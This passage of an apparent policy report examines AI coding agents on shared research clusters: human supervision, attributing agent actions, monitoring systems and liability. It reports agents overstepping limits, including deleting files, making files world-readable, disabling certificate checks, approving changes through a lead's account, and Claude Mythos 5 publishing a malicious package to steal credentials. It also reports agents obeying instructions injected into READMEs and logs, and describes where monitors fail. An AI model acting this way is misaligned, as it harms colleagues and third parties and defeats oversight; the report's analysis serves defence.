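Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review agents' actions more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. This suggests that a warning page is unlikely to solve the problem.

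Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do to the files, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

Asking users for approval less often may not be enough to make their supervision effective. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group was asked to approve every action. Another first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9.

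The group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, by about 20 percentage points. Its members had mostly chosen "ask", and they then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The tasks involved activities such as email and payments, so the result may not apply to a cluster. But it suggests that people who get fewer prompts don't necessarily read them more carefully.

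Anthropic's own remedy is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans on 14 August, two weeks after the Harvard measurements ended. Enterprise customers still had to choose it. A researcher who accepts the default will see far fewer prompts and may well be safer, but will answer for many actions that only a model has reviewed.

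### Agents that take on days of work

Agents are also taking on longer tasks. METR, which tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models now succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

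*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that METR's figures describe the difficulty of a task rather than the time a model spends on it. The agent may therefore finish much sooner, which makes supervision harder. A researcher could hand over 27 hours of work in the morning and have more than three working days of output to check by the afternoon. About half of such attempts fail, so skipping the check would be reckless.

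The exact lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found the doubling time robust, but plausible errors in the human completion times could more than double the task lengths or cut them by more than half. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) argues that real work is much messier than METR's tests. He finds that estimates based on METR's work are 33 times as long as the tasks AI reliably completes inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google.

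Even if Naam is right, supervising an agent isn't easy. At the median rate on Harvard's cluster, an agent issues about 420 commands in just two hours. If it can't work reliably for that long, its user has even more reason to read those commands.

### Supervising plans and results

Users could supervise agents the way managers supervise employees, by agreeing on a plan and checking the result rather than watching every step. NERSC recommends that users review an agent's plan before it starts, because this can reveal wrong assumptions and unsafe actions.

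Users seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan tells them more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge by. A researcher who would approve `python tidy.py` might well hesitate over a plan that includes "delete all intermediate files in the project directory".

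But judging by their other interventions, people seem to reject plans mostly for reasons that have little to do with safety. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Plan review can become a formality too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners and found that six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or skipped the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check it afterwards. Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions and lets the user correct them one by one. The 16 developers who tried it reported feeling more in control but spent longer on the review.

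Agents also depart from their plans. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 agent runs in which this happened frequently. A user who approves a plan may therefore not have approved what the agent actually does.

Checking results works best for code, because Git keeps the earlier versions and tests can catch many mistakes. The difficulty is how much code agents produce. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up.

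On a shared cluster, the more serious problem is that much of the possible harm never appears in the result. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to download a dataset and plot it. The plan is sensible and the plot is correct. But to download the data, the agent put the lab's API key into a command that everyone on the login node could read. Even after carefully checking the plan and the plot, the researcher doesn't know about the leak. The command history might reveal it, but only 20% of the developers in that survey logged or audited what their agents did.

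An agent with its user's credentials can perform the check meant for the user. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Of 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent submitted through the technical lead's account.

Approving each job, as Safdar and Saadeldin could probably have done, may be the most practical compromise on a cluster. Agents at Harvard took a median of 16.3 minutes to revise and resubmit a job, so a researcher who approves each job script would make about four decisions an hour instead of more than 200. That would leave time to read each script properly, even with two or three agents. Job approval wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a key between jobs, so the agent would still need a sandbox.

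### A study that could settle the question

Most of this evidence is about how people supervise agents in practice, but whether it is fair to hold users responsible depends on how well they could supervise agents. A centre could argue that users who click through prompts are careless and deserve the blame. Answering that argument would require a study of people who have good reason to supervise their agents carefully and are trying hard to do so.

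Such a study could recruit researchers who already use agents on a cluster and assign them at random to one of three kinds of supervision. One group would approve every command, a second would approve plans and job scripts, then check the results, and a third would rely on an automated reviewer. Half of each group would earn a bonus for every dangerous action they caught.

The experimenters would plant fake dangers in users' ordinary work over several weeks. This needn't put any files at risk, since Anthropic changed only the text of a prompt and Yan simulated the whole day. The study should record the share of dangers users caught in time, how long they spent supervising, and how many agents they were running.

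If the study planted one danger per person, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 30%. At least 235 people on Harvard's cluster had agents that deleted files during the measurements, so a few large centres could run the study together.

If the researchers with a bonus caught nearly all the dangers, centres would have good grounds for blaming a user who didn't. If they did so with one agent but not with three, limiting the number of agents would make more sense than a general instruction to monitor them. If they missed most of the dangers even with one agent, centres could no longer assume that a careful user would have prevented the harm.

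The effect of the written rule on what agents do needs a separate test. Several centres could start recording agent activity as the Harvard team did, then publish the same rule on different, randomly chosen dates and compare violations before and after.

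## Can a centre tell an agent's actions from its user's?

To find out whether a rule changes what agents do, a centre has to know which actions agents took. Attribution means establishing whether a person or an agent took a recorded action and, if it was an agent, which one. Most ways of enforcing the rules also depend on attribution.

Arizona's staff can't fairly enforce a ban on autonomous agents if they can't tell which jobs agents submitted. A centre that wants to give agents a smaller share of a login node than people get has to know which processes are the agents'. RCAC can decide who is responsible for a deleted directory without knowing whether the user or an agent deleted it, but it would need to know this to set a fair penalty, because deleting a colleague's results on purpose is much worse than running an agent that misreads a path.

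### Why the records look the same

Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, examines what a cluster's usual controls can verify. Logging in establishes who the user is, file permissions determine what the account may open, and the scheduler's records show how much computing time it used. An agent working under its user's account passes all of these checks as the user.

Agents leave some traces, such as the process records the Harvard team used and the audit log USC's hook keeps, but neither covers every agent.

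Even the people who run an agent may not be able to show afterwards which actions were the agent's and which were a person's. *ASCEND* describes an agent that diagnosed and repaired failed jobs from a laptop. The researchers didn't keep its transcripts, and they acknowledge that nobody can independently verify which repairs the agent decided on or how often a person stepped in. A centre that received only the resulting SSH commands would have even less information.

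Some designers deliberately have agents share their users' accounts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows in which every agent runs with its user's ID and access token. The agent never has privileges the user lacks, and when it submits work to computers the user has leased, the allocation stays tied to the right person. These advantages don't help a centre tell the agent's actions from the user's.

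### Matching logs at Wharton

Wharton believes that agents are probably already at work on campus systems, with "no reliable means of detection". An agent that operates the user's own browser is the hardest to detect, because it has the user's login and network address. Some of these agents imitate how people move around a page, and some solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Wharton compares the problem to detecting a malicious insider, only some of whose activity is suspect.

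The school can block known agents by their network addresses or by the name their software sends to websites. But an exception for one approved use of an agent can also let through unapproved uses of it.

Wharton therefore proposes to compare logs from three places: the agent service, the MCP server and the destination system that holds the data. It draws these conclusions:

| Agent service | MCP server | Destination system | Conclusion |
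|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Logged | Logged | Valid request |
| Not logged | Logged | Logged | Unapproved agent access |
| Not logged | Not logged | Logged | Unapproved agent access |

Suppose an instructor asks Penn's version of ChatGPT to fetch grades from Canvas through an MCP server. The request appears in all three logs. If the instructor connects a personal ChatGPT account instead, Penn has no log from the agent service, and its absence is easy to notice. The MCP server would also ask users to confirm that they are connecting from an approved account, and comparing the logs can expose a false or mistaken answer.

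The logs may also show a request that left the agent service but never reached its destination, which could mean that data is going somewhere else. If the instructor asked only for grades but the agent also opened students' disability records, the agent may have followed a hidden instruction.

The last row of the table is much less convincing. A person who opens Canvas in a browser also leaves an entry only in the destination's log, and so does an agent that controls that browser. Wharton's conclusion holds only if the destination has already identified the request as coming from an agent, and Wharton itself writes that destination systems can't reliably do this. The method should catch unapproved agents that use the MCP server, but it misses those that imitate their users.

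A computing centre would have the same difficulty if it compared an agent's audit log with the scheduler's records. A job missing from the audit log might have been submitted by a private copy of Claude Code or by a researcher who typed `sbatch`. The centre could tell which only if agents and people accessed the system by different routes.

### Giving the agent its own identity

One way to separate an agent's actions from its user's is to give the agent its own identity, linked to the user's. *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all bound to the person or system that operates them. The post warns that running agents under local user accounts "undermines non-repudiation", the ability to prove who did or authorised something.

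Suppose a researcher wants an agent to rerun failed simulations overnight. On a cluster with agent identities, this might work as follows:

1. The researcher logs in and requests a credential for the agent. It lasts 12 hours, allows changes in one project directory and permits up to 20 jobs.
2. The agent uses this credential instead of the researcher's login.
3. The scheduler and the file system record the agent's identity, and the centre keeps a record of the researcher who requested it.
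4. If the agent causes trouble at 3 a.m., staff revoke its credential. The researcher's own jobs keep running.

The centre could then give agents a separate quota and tell whether an agent or its user deleted a file. The researcher would still be recorded as the person responsible for the agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, cites a similar recommendation that every identity issued to software should have an "owner of record".

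No single existing type of credential does all of this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares four:

| Credential | What it covers | How it ends | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed API key | A whole account or service | Someone withdraws it by hand | A link to the task, its sponsor or a time limit |
| Delegated token (OAuth) | Chosen functions or resources | Depends on the system | Fine enough limits |
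| Proof of the user's identity (OpenID Connect) | Who the user is | With the login session | Permission for a particular action |
| Workload identity | A running program and its environment | Expires quickly | Evidence of what the user delegated |

The comparison recommends combining several of the methods. A workload identity would show which program is acting, and a delegated token would show what the user allowed it to do.

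Another approach keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a separate custodian holds them, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing them. The user approves a precisely described operation, and the custodian checks the approval and carries out the operation itself. The custodian can also log each approval with the action it allowed.

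A separate identity is useful only if the agent can't switch back to the user's. An agent that can read its user's home directory may find an SSH key there and log in as the user. NIST warns that agents can pick up forgotten credentials in this way, so the centre would have to deny the agent's identity access to the user's private files.

### What the standards bodies have produced

The technology for agent identities is further along than the guidance on using it. OAuth already handles delegation, and the SPIFFE framework already gives running programs cryptographic identities. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early-stage.

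NIST's own project began in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed to demonstrate how access systems could distinguish agents from people and link each agent's actions to a user. Much of the paper consists of questions for outside experts, including how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. This is a serious problem for research, where an agent may need a different dataset or program halfway through a task.

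The project covers organisations that control both the agents and the systems they use. Its three suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development. Its initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, and the paper doesn't discuss shared research clusters.

Progress since then has been gradual. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series of posts on 27 October. In a conference session on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported over 600 formal responses to the concept paper but still described the demonstration project as planned. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has also published guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), dated 20 March.

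A computing centre can therefore use existing parts to issue agent credentials now, but it will have to work out for itself how to integrate those parts with Slurm and a shared file system.

### When the agent follows someone else's instructions

Even if a centre knows that an agent ran a command, it may not know whose instruction the agent was following. Li uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an agent that has valid credentials but follows injected instructions.

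Suppose a researcher belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. Someone has planted an instruction in the job's log to copy data from project B, and the agent follows it. The researcher has read access to both projects, so the file system allows the copy. A log of the agent's actions would show that the agent read project B, but not that the planted instruction was the reason.

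The agent can't avoid the danger by ignoring logs, because it needs them to diagnose the failure. An attacker can also plant text in a shared directory, where an agent may read it long after the attacker has gone.

Li argues that centres need to record the task as well as the account. Li also argues that the agent's software should have a record of which resources the task requires, and should track whether each piece of text came from the user, a file, a tool or another agent. The paper offers an argument and a research plan but reports no experiments. Li's planned benchmark, TaskBound, would test whether agents finish legitimate work on a cluster and whether planted instructions can redirect them.

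### Checks before a job starts

Several research systems limit what an agent can do with valid credentials. In *Diamond Agent*, the agent or its user first states the smallest and largest amounts of computing power a job could use. Fixed rules then reject any machine that the user isn't authorised to use, that can't run the job or that would exceed a time limit. They also compare the predicted charge with the user's limit for the task at each site. If a job needs at least four graphics processors for 12 hours, or 48 processor-hours, and the user has allowed only 40 at a site, the service won't place the job there.

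The language model can draft the request but can't override the rules. The service records where the request came from, how much it granted and why it rejected other machines. These records are useful evidence for attribution, but they belong to the service, so a centre would need access to them. The service also doesn't restrict what the submitted code does once it runs.

*ASCEND* has a simpler checker that compares a job request with a site's rules before submission. The check is optional because the agent keeps ordinary shell access and can call the scheduler directly.

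### Supervision while a job runs

Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, presents a system called Enclawed that continues to supervise a job after launch. It works in four steps:

1. A gate reads the agent's launch command and compares it with a list of permitted programs and limits on size and time. It refuses any launch it can't fully interpret.
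2. The gate logs its decision, with the program, the size of the job and a digital fingerprint of any job script.
3. Once the job starts, a supervisor runs beside each of its processes and regularly sends a signed message that its security hardware is intact. In return it receives permission to continue for a few seconds.
4. If that permission runs out, the supervisor pauses the process. If the hardware reports tampering, the supervisor kills it.

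This protects a running job from a compromised machine, but the system doesn't check whether the job is computing the right thing. In one test, 16 agents each had to measure the pressure of a simulated fluid. Only five reported a figure within 1% of their own simulation's log, and none of the errors broke the rules.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AEGIS, that comes closer to the task records Li called for in July. AEGIS gives each agent a profile of the files, network addresses and tools its task requires, and ties the profile to the Slurm job. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. A monitor on each compute node watches the requests that the agent's programs make to the operating system. If a request falls outside the profile, AEGIS can slow, suspend or end the job.

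In the example with two projects, the profile would list only project A, so reading project B would be a violation even though the account allows it. But an agent that followed a hidden instruction to change a parameter in project A could stay within its profile. Profiles may also be hard to write for exploratory research, because researchers often don't know in advance which files they will need.

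### How far the tests go

The teams tested different things, and none of the results shows how well a system would work for hundreds of users on a busy cluster.

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Diamond Agent* | 83 jobs on four working supercomputers, and one deliberately impossible request | Typically finished within seconds of the fastest option; rejected the impossible request |
| *ASCEND*'s optional checker | 30 constructed violations and 14 legitimate requests | Rejected 29 violations and held one for approval; denied three legitimate requests |
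| Enclawed | Five runs of 16 agents on one workstation, some with planted instructions | Denied all 24 planted launches; allowed all 108 legitimate ones |
| AEGIS | Four kinds of attack, plus harmless workflows | Detected all four; no false alarms |

The first test mainly measured speed and did not expose the service to hostile agents. The three wrongly denied requests in the second test would matter on a real cluster, because researchers whose valid jobs fail the check will soon look for a way around it.

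Metere's perfect score comes from a small language model and a narrow policy, under which each agent could run one program on one processor. Any planted launch that exceeded this limit was easy to recognise. A real research group uses many programs and job sizes, so its policy would have to be looser. Metere also works for the company that makes Enclawed.

AEGIS detected all four attacks when it combined task limits with a list of known injection patterns, but the task limits alone detected 75%. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can disguise known patterns, so the lower figure is probably a better estimate of how well AEGIS would detect new attacks.

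### Staff time, privacy and ways around the system

Matching logs requires staff as well as software. In Wharton's example of ChatGPT and Canvas, one team must be able to see the logs of both systems and of the MCP server between them, and to act on a suspicious request within an agreed time. Wharton expects that its capacity to do this may limit how many systems it can connect. A team like BriCS, with more than 100 users for each member of staff, could hardly review every unmatched request by hand.

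Closer monitoring also means changing the cluster. AEGIS relies on eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core. Metere points out that administrators have to review these programs, install them on every node and maintain them through every upgrade. Enclawed avoids this work by running entirely under the user's account, which makes it easier to adopt. But a researcher can start an agent without it, so a centre couldn't rely on it to identify every agent.

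Detailed logs are a risk to privacy. A researcher's prompts may contain unpublished ideas or confidential data, and a student's may describe an illness. Wharton would ideally record requests and results in enough detail to compare them. Failing that, it would keep only enough to establish that a request and a result occurred and were related. A centre could attribute actions using only the agent's identity, the time and the job number. It would need more detail to spot a hidden instruction, but it could allow access to that detail only for investigating actual incidents.

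Users who avoid the official route are the hardest problem. In all four cases reported in *ASCEND*, the work was done with ordinary scheduler commands instead of the project's checker. If the project's developers didn't need the checker for their own work, busy researchers are unlikely to choose it without a reason. Someone who wants to hide an agent can run it on a laptop and send commands through a normal login.

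NIST writes that for consumers the "secure path" will also have to be the "easy path", and the same is true for researchers. If an agent credential brings only a smaller quota and more monitoring, researchers will keep running agents under their own logins. To give them a reason to identify their agents, a centre could let agents with their own credentials work overnight without approval for each command, within the credential's limits on files and jobs.

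## Who should answer when the user could not have prevented the harm?

A centre that can prove an agent deleted a colleague's files still has to decide what should happen to the person who started the agent. A rule that the account holder is "responsible" doesn't settle this, because the word covers three different burdens.

### Contact, sanction and payment

The lightest responsibility is to be the centre's contact and help put things right. LUMI's terms of use (10 February 2026) make each project's PI the main contact between the project and the centre. The University of Arizona expects researchers to help its staff work out what an agent did.

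Being subject to sanctions is a heavier burden. LUMI may suspend or close an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach of its terms. NERSC warns that violations of its policy may bring "administrative or legal sanctions".

The heaviest responsibility a user can bear is paying for the damage. LUMI's users are liable for any damage and costs to LUMI that result from breaking its terms, even after their accounts have closed. The terms forbid users to "deliberately disrupt" the system, but the ban on interfering with other people's use doesn't mention intent, so an agent's accident might count as a breach. The *Aitta Terms Of Use*, which cover an AI service from CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, require users to defend CSC at their own expense against any third party's claim about their use of the service.

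It makes sense for the account holder to be the contact in almost every case, whether or not they are at fault. They know what they asked the agent to do, they usually have the transcript, and helping takes only a few hours.

A sanction is harder to justify if the user could not have acted better, although a centre may need to suspend an account for a day while it finds out what happened. Making the user pay is even harder to justify, because a doctoral student could owe more than they earn in a year for harm they could not have prevented. Whether a sanction or a payment is fair depends on who could have prevented the harm, who knew of the risk and who can afford the loss.

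Apart from the account holder, the PI, the centre, the harness vendor or the model developer could be held responsible. For Claude Code and Codex, the vendor is also the model developer.

### Ten thousand separate jobs

One accident Ross fears at CHTC is an agent submitting 10,000 separate jobs because its user said "run at scale". If a mistake in the script left every job hanging until its time limit, and each job held four processor cores for an hour, the project would lose 40,000 core-hours.

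The researcher could have prevented this by giving a clearer instruction or reading the first job script. RCAC also tells users to have their agents set an explicit time limit on every job. A ten-minute limit would have cut the loss to under 7,000 core-hours.

The centre could have prevented the harm more reliably by capping jobs per user, and its staff knew of the danger. A new user may not know that a single job array puts much less load on the scheduler than many separate jobs. The agent may lack this information too, since, as NCAR points out, an assistant doesn't have a centre's policy unless someone provides it. But some researchers have good reasons to run thousands of jobs, and a low cap would hinder them. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* leaves open whether such limits belong in the agent, the harness or the scheduler.

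Holding only the user accountable works fairly well here. The researcher gave a vague instruction and could have checked the result, so a warning is reasonable. The loss is mostly computing time, which the centre can deduct from the project's allocation without anyone having to pay. If the centre had set no limit, it would be fair for it to refund part of that time.

### Instructions hidden in a package

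Suppose a researcher asks an agent to install a package for reading microscope images. The package's README file contains an instruction for AI agents to upload the lab's configuration files to an outside server. The agent follows it and uploads the files, which include an API key.

An attack on a cluster is more likely to come through code or packages fetched from public sites than through a web search. According to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, 58.1% of the people who used agents on Harvard's cluster had them fetch such code or packages, and 15.6% had them search the web.

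The attacker is to blame, but the university will probably never find them. The researcher had some warning, because LUMI and other centres tell users about malicious packages and hidden instructions. LUMI advises users to review what an agent installs, or to install packages themselves before starting the agent. This is good advice, but one package can bring in dozens of others, and few people could read all their documentation. The agent might also read the README later, while working out how to use the package.

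The vendor and the developer could do more. Li and the Harvard paper both suggest tracking the source of the text an agent reads. A privileged action, such as changing file permissions, would then need authority from the user rather than from a README. Neither a researcher nor a PI can add this to Claude Code. The centre could block outgoing connections, but agents need many of them for legitimate downloads.

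The researcher should still be the contact, since someone has to cancel any exposed key quickly. If the researcher followed the centre's advice, a sanction would only punish bad luck. An organisation, rather than an individual, should pay any large costs, such as a partner's claim over leaked data.

### A wrong command in the centre's own skill

A centre publishes a skill with instructions for agents to delete old temporary files from a certain directory. A year later, staff reorganise the storage, and the same path now leads to data that several groups share. Nobody updates the skill, and an agent following it deletes the data.

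A researcher who reviewed the skill first, as FASRC requires, could have read every line and found nothing wrong, because the command was correct when the centre wrote it. Only the centre's staff knew about the change, and only they could have corrected the skill for everyone.

Ross ended his talk with several open questions, including "Where are the boundaries of responsibility?" He also asked how much a centre should care when an agent gives a user bad options for a job file. A centre should care a great deal if the bad options come from its own skill.

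The researcher should report the problem but shouldn't face a sanction. Whether the centre should pay full damages is less clear. Centres publish skills as free advice and might stop if each one exposed them to a large claim, which would leave agents to guess. It would be better for the centre to correct the skill, restore whatever it can and give the affected groups computing time to repeat the lost work. At present even that would usually be voluntary, since centres generally don't offer to compensate users for lost data.

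### A model that acts recklessly

Holding only the user accountable is hardest to justify when an agent ignores a clear instruction. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to work in one directory and to stop if the disk fills up. When the disk fills up, the agent deletes a colleague's old results to make room.

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* describes milder behaviour of this kind. When agents met an obstacle such as a permission error, some made files accessible to every user on the system or switched off the checks that confirm a website is genuine.

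The researcher could have prevented the deletion with a sandbox, if one was available and worked. A researcher who turned off a working sandbox deserves much of the blame. If no working sandbox was available, the researcher had only the instruction to rely on, and evidence from one developer suggests that even its own staff couldn't have predicted how a model would behave.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter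 a security company's database.

Anthropic found that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been willing to cause harm in order to finish a task. Its staff had missed this in several ways:

- Their testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents, because they had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.
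- In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September they concluded that they had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.
- One incident took place in January, and they didn't find it until August, after their first search had missed it.
- They couldn't identify a single root cause.

A developer can rerun its models from any point in a transcript and examine their internal activity. If its staff still needed months to understand how an agent caused harm, a researcher who had only a terminal window could hardly have predicted it.

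The incidents differ from the researcher's case. The models were running without their usual safeguards and had been instructed to carry out an attack, and Anthropic considers the models' behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The prompts also didn't state which systems were off limits. Clearer limits might have helped with Claude Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of its incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Similar hints that the setting was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

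Anthropic's earlier reports on its models had already described milder forms of the behaviour. Its staff therefore knew about this kind of risk, though not how severe it could be, and they knew far more about it than their customers did. The company could also do more about it than its customers could. It found that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

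### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to hold a developer legally responsible for its agents' actions. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

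Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance because it developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

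*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has worked openly to understand and fix the problem. OpenAI's spokesperson also said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI was running these agents itself, so the suit doesn't address who should answer when a customer runs the agent. A computing centre could even cite it to support the rule that whoever runs an agent answers for it. But Bonta's argument about foreseeability could extend to agents that a company sells. A company that knew of dozens of incidents its customers hadn't heard about was much better placed to prevent the next one, and if even the company couldn't have foreseen the harm, its customers couldn't have either.

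A win for California wouldn't necessarily help anyone who had lost data. According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution of money the company improperly obtained, and the surrender of related profits.

### What the EU's product liability rules cover

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), provides for compensation and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

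The directive is about to take effect and will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it.

Several of its provisions would suit a researcher very well:

- A manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its contract.
- The manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because an outsider, such as the author of a malicious package, also contributed to the damage. It can shrink if the injured person was at fault.
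- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume a defect that the claimant shows to be likely.
- A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow the defect to be discovered. The test is objective, so it probably wouldn't be enough that the company's own staff had failed to anticipate it.

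But the directive leaves out most of what an agent can damage on a cluster. Only natural persons can claim, so a university can't. Compensation covers death, injury, property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and data that isn't used professionally. If a defective agent wiped a colleague's home directory, they might have a claim for family photos but not for ten years of measurements. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that companies that sell agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for lost money.

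A centre's faulty skill would probably fall outside the directive too, because it exempts free and open-source software from outside commercial activity.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. For now, anyone who loses research data must rely on contracts and national law.

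### The case for holding only the user responsible

A researcher who can't control an agent can still choose not to run it. This is a better argument for holding only users accountable than the claim that careful users can prevent every accident. If users are accountable only when they are careless, someone who takes every precaution has no reason to keep an agent away from a directory where one mistake would be disastrous. Holding users accountable for any harm the agent causes means they have to consider whether using it is worth the risk at all.

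The researcher also benefits from the agent's work, while the colleague whose files it deletes does not. If neither was careless, it seems fairer for the researcher to bear the loss, because the researcher chose to run the agent.

The rule is also clear, so the colleague knows whom to approach and staff don't have to investigate five parties before acting. Arizona's policy states that using AI "does not transfer responsibility", which rules out the excuse that the AI did it.

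These are good reasons for the researcher to answer to the colleague, but much weaker reasons to excuse the centre and the developer entirely, since they also made choices. The centre published the skill, and the developer sold the agent and profits from its use. Suspending the researcher won't correct the skill, so the next person's agent will run the same command.

A clear rule can also allow the loss to be shared. Under the EU directive, when several companies are liable, each can be responsible for all of the damage, and a company that pays can then seek a share from the others. Similarly, a university could let the colleague bring the problem to one office, and the university could work out afterwards who should bear the cost.

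### Sharing the responsibility

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* proposes treating agents as principals with their own policies. The agents would also have to take site rules and the cost of shared resources into account. Skills and other extensions would come with a statement of what they can do, and the centre would use its policy to decide which to admit.

A centre that admits a skill in this way can reasonably be held responsible for that decision. But the paper doesn't address who should pay for the harm. An agent has no money, so a person or an organisation has to cover the loss.

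In the four cases, a fair division might look like this:

| Case | Contact | Sanction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 jobs | Account holder | Warning; more if they ignored an earlier one | Project's allocation, with a partial refund if the centre set no limit |
| Hidden instructions | Account holder | None if they followed the centre's precautions | University, then the vendor or developer |
| Centre's faulty skill | Account holder | None | Centre |
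| Reckless model | Account holder | Only if they disabled or ignored a working safeguard | University, then the vendor or developer |

The PI isn't named, but still loses the compute time that the 10,000 jobs took from the project's allocation. A PI who told a student to run agents without safeguards should also face the sanction in the student's place.

The entry "Then the vendor or developer" is the least realistic part of the table, because their contracts exclude or cap most claims for lost data, and the EU directive doesn't cover research data. Until that changes, the university would usually have to pay. That is still better than making the researcher pay, because a university can spread a rare loss across thousands of users and is in a stronger position to demand better terms from the vendor.
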